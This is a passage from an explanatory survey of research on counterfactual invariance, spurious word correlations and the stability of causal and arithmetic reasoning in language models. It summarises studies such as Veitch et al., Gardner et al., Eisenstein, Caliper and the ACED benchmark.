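Usually nobody can check this condition directly, because nobody sees the review a critic would have written if the same film had been a horror film instead of a comedy. But Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model leaves a trace in ordinary data, provided that someone has recorded Z or a stand-in for it. The trace depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label:

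- **The label causes the text.** A critic forms an opinion of a film, expressed as a star rating, and writes a review to match. The irrelevant attribute is the film's genre. Among reviews with the same rating, an invariant model's predictions must not depend on genre.
- **The text causes the label.** Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful. The irrelevant attribute is the review's sentiment. If sentiment and votes are associated only through a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant model's predictions must not depend on sentiment across all reviews taken together.

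Suppose 80% of comedies and 20% of horror films get good ratings, and a model reads only the opinion words, which match the rating 90% of the time in both genres. In the shopping example, suppose half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment, and a model labels exactly those as helpful. Shoppers find 90% of detailed positive reviews helpful and 50% of short ones. For negative reviews the figures are 50% and 10%, because book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. The table shows how often each model predicts "good" or "helpful":

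| Attribute | All reviews | Only reviews that really are good or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (comedy, horror) | 74%, 26% | 90%, 90% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative) | 50%, 50% | 64%, 83% |

Neither model depends on the irrelevant attribute, yet each would fail the test meant for the other. A developer who picks the wrong test could therefore penalise a model for behaving well.

Veitch and colleagues found the same in experiments with BERT, an early language model. They added a training penalty on differences in predictions between groups of reviews. In one experiment, the rating caused the text, and the shortcut was artificial marks on the words "the" and "a". With the penalty that matched this causal direction, changing the marks flipped only 1.4% of predictions. The other penalty got the figure no lower than 2.8% and damaged accuracy. On real reviews, the wrong penalty could make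 the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without one.

A model can pass the test without being invariant. If changing the genre turned as many predictions from good to bad as from bad to good, the percentages would stay the same. Full invariance can also be too strict. An enthusiastic shopper may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore that extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. Whether the detail is a legitimate clue depends on the model's purpose and can't be determined from the data.

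### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a rule that would avoid such case-by-case judgements. They argue that no single word should carry any information about the label in a proper test of language understanding. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. On this view, every link between a single word and a label is spurious, including the link between "amazing" and praise.

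They also show how easily such links arise. Suppose someone collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source, but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another. Among the collected reviews with that word, the share that are positive is

1 / (2 − r)

This is 67% if r is one half. More data collected in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the bias easier to detect. A word that goes with positive reviews 52% of the time looks like chance after 1,000 appearances, but not after 20,000.

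Gardner and colleagues found many such words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. On average, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the strongest statistical links to a label than for words with weak ones.

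In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied with a toy language whose sentences have three parts, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". Only the last two parts determine the sentiment. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "was not" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it, as in XOR. We therefore can't tell from correlation alone whether a word is a shortcut or whether changing it would change the sentiment.

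Eisenstein adds that single words are uninformative only if several frequencies balance exactly, and that a larger grammar requires more such balances. Almost no natural text would meet these conditions. Identifying the harmful correlations therefore requires some knowledge of the task, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not change with the actors' names.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Gardner and colleagues accept using "amazing" to classify reviews accurately, but object to it in tests of understanding. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for robustness, because tastes in pizza may well differ between two cities, but "amazing" is unlikely to become negative in either.

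### Arithmetic with new words and numbers

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures both desirable and undesirable changes in language models' answers. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The answer should still be 25 if the numbers become 10 and 15, but should change to 32 if they become 12 and 20. Similarly, changing the story to one about different objects should not affect the answer if the problem still requires addition, but should if it now requires subtraction.

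The study tested thirteen GPT-type models on 437 templates with two numbers each. Robustness did not improve steadily with model size. Models up to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, did far better. One of them, Davinci-003, changed its answer in only 17% of cases where the numbers changed but the correct result did not. On problems with three numbers, this rose to 87%.

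The GPT-3 models had also received extra training on instructions, so size may not explain the jump. In the LLaMA family, the difference between how often the models changed their answers when they should have and when they should not have grew as the models grew from 7 to 30 billion parameters. Instruction training alone barely widened this difference. Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of the smallest LLaMA model, made fewer unwanted changes but also fewer wanted ones.

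### Stable judges that miss what changed

Alpaca's result shows why invariance is not enough, since a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in language models that grade other texts. The researchers had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They edited each claim either in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as changing its length or formatting, or in ways that should. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach.

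The researchers set each judge's threshold so that the judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A developer who tested only for stability would have rated all the judges highly.

All seven judges were better at detecting relevant edits that widened a claim's scope than those that strengthened its commitment, by 12 percentage points on average. For example, suppose a study finds that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin. The first kind of edit extends the claim to all basins, while the second changes "may improve" to "substantially improves".

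Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added unrelated emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories. These additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists remained similar in meaning.

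These findings suggest that the models are hard to distract, though a model that listed harm, honesty and fairness for every case would also look stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models identify the right features when there is no noise. Their measure compares the overall meaning of two lists, so it might miss a small but crucial difference, such as whether someone had consented.

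### A pronoun for somebody else

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found much less stability. The models filled a gap in a sentence with "he" or "she". In one example, a mechanic calls a customer to report finishing a repair, and the gap refers to the mechanic, whose gender the sentence doesn't indicate. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence before it that used "her" or "his" for the customer, which also gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

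The extra pronoun nevertheless had a large effect, and all five models tended to repeat its gender. Without context, the choices of four of the models correlated with cultural stereotypes about the roles, but most of these correlations vanished when the extra sentence was added, so it would also change the results of a bias test. GPT OSS 20B showed very little overall preference for either gender in isolated sentences, but the added pronoun strongly affected its choices.

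A simple habit of copying the last pronoun could explain part of this. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a method called Contextuality-by-Default. It asks whether a model could have a fixed leaning for each person that the extra pronoun merely pushes up or down. Where even this cannot account for the answers, they call the dependence on context irreducible. They found it in the following shares of 180 pairs of sentence templates:

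| Model | Pairs with irreducible context dependence |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

These are real failures of invariance, because the customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's. But they may overstate how unstable models are on other tasks, because a slight influence can decide between two equally good answers. The order of the two pronouns in the prompt also affected the results. For GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs showed irreducible dependence when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine option came first. The models are fairly small, and there are no human results for comparison.

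### Causal judgements under new names and noise

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested how stable causal reasoning is in more than 20 models. Every question involved two independent causes of one effect, such as rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a lawn wet. Someone who finds the lawn wet and then learns that the sprinkler was on should think rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Psychologists call this explaining away.

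The size of the effect depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose it rains half the time and the sprinkler runs half the time. Each wets the lawn with probability 0.8, and other sources of water wet it with probability 0.1. If the lawn is wet, the probability of rain is 89% with the sprinkler off and 54% with it on, a difference of 35 percentage points. The human study that supplied the questions gave no such figures, and people's judgements differed by only about 10 points. Most of the language models showed a larger difference than people did. Most also avoided another common human error, treating the presence of one cause as evidence for the other before anything is known about the effect.

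Dettki and colleagues asked 11 questions about this structure under eight conditions. The conditions varied whether the variables had familiar names or random strings, whether the prompt included irrelevant text, and whether the model answered directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in all eight. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a good deal when it answered directly and much less when it reasoned step by step. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

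The questions gave no probabilities, so they had no single correct answers. The researchers instead checked whether each language model's answers were consistent with one another, by fitting a small causal model to ten answers and predicting the eleventh. Such consistency is better evidence of causal reasoning than stability alone. But the prompts stated what caused what, so the experiment shows that some language models can use a causal description and doesn't show that they can discover one. It also covers only one causal structure.

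Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after a similar change of names. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders in yes-or-no questions from the CLadder benchmark, leaving the causal relations and probabilities the same. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models (Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the familiar names accounted for roughly two thirds of the models' advantage over guessing. Nine larger models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, dropped by an average of 6.7 points.

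The drop was larger on topics where people have strong beliefs about causes, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). This suggests that the models partly relied on associations they had already learned for the words. Yu and Zhou note that accuracy did not fall on questions about plain associations, which they take as evidence that placeholders don't simply make questions harder. That argument is weak, because the small models scored only 51% on those questions to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

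The larger drops that Yu and Zhou report on two other benchmarks are not clear failures of invariance. The questions in these benchmarks required common sense, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1. A reader can work out what would have happened if a cook had put the bread in the freezer instead of the toaster, but not what would have happened if X1 had put X2 in X3 instead of X4. The nine larger models lost an average of 30 points on one benchmark and 18 on the other, but a good reasoner should also do worse without the information the nouns carried.

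The CLadder questions still contained everything needed for an answer, so the models' answers should have stayed the same. But Yu and Zhou's main tests allowed only an immediate answer. Since reasoning made many of Dettki and colleagues' models more stable, the drops may be a poor guide to what models can do when they can reason first. Prompts that encouraged structured reasoning narrowed the gap in some of Yu and Zhou's models, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the original questions, which makes a model more invariant without making it better.

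### Telling stability from reliance on causes

A model can give steady answers because it has learned a reliable association, without knowing what causes what. To tell the two apart, a test has to include changes that affect the association and the causal effect differently. The earlier ice cream example, in which the sun causes both the shorts and the purchases, can supply them. These figures are for the sunnier place:

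| Description given to the model | Purchase on days with shorts | Purchase if someone imposes shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 77% |
| Placeholders for "shorts" and "ice cream" | 88% | 77% |
| The person picks clothes by tossing a coin | 77% | 77% |
| Same records, but the shorts themselves cause the purchases | 88% | 88% |

A model that relies on familiar words may fail when the placeholders replace them. One that relies on associations will get the middle column right, but will repeat those figures in the last column, where the first two rows will be wrong. Only a model that uses the stated causes will get every entry right. Testers would need many such sets with different numbers and stories, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. They should also repeat each prompt unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

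*CausalFlip* (2026) tests language models with questions about common causes, chains of causes and common effects. Methods that relied heavily on the wording of the questions failed, and training on intermediate steps of causal reasoning improved accuracy.

The ACED benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which assigns causal roles at random, is the closest to such a test for the newest models. In some of its simulated systems, the records make a helpful control look harmful. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 38%. A model that trusted the correlation would move the control in the wrong direction, so these successes are evidence that the models can act on experimental results even when the records are misleading. The figures for the two GPT models are rough because they come from three runs on only six such systems.

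The overall results also varied by chance. When only repairs with a correct explanation were counted, GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43%, 22% and 31% of cases in three runs on the same systems. In a single run of this benchmark, a ten-point difference after a change of wording would therefore be weak evidence that the wording mattered.

Performance also depended on the kind of causal task. In ACED's companion test, models had to list all the causes or effects of a variable, or choose a safe intervention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored up to 94% and GPT-6 Astra at most 77%, although GPT-6 Astra did better on repairs. A successful repair often didn't show understanding, since only 55% of the working fixes from the 12 models that attempted repairs came with a correct account of the cause.
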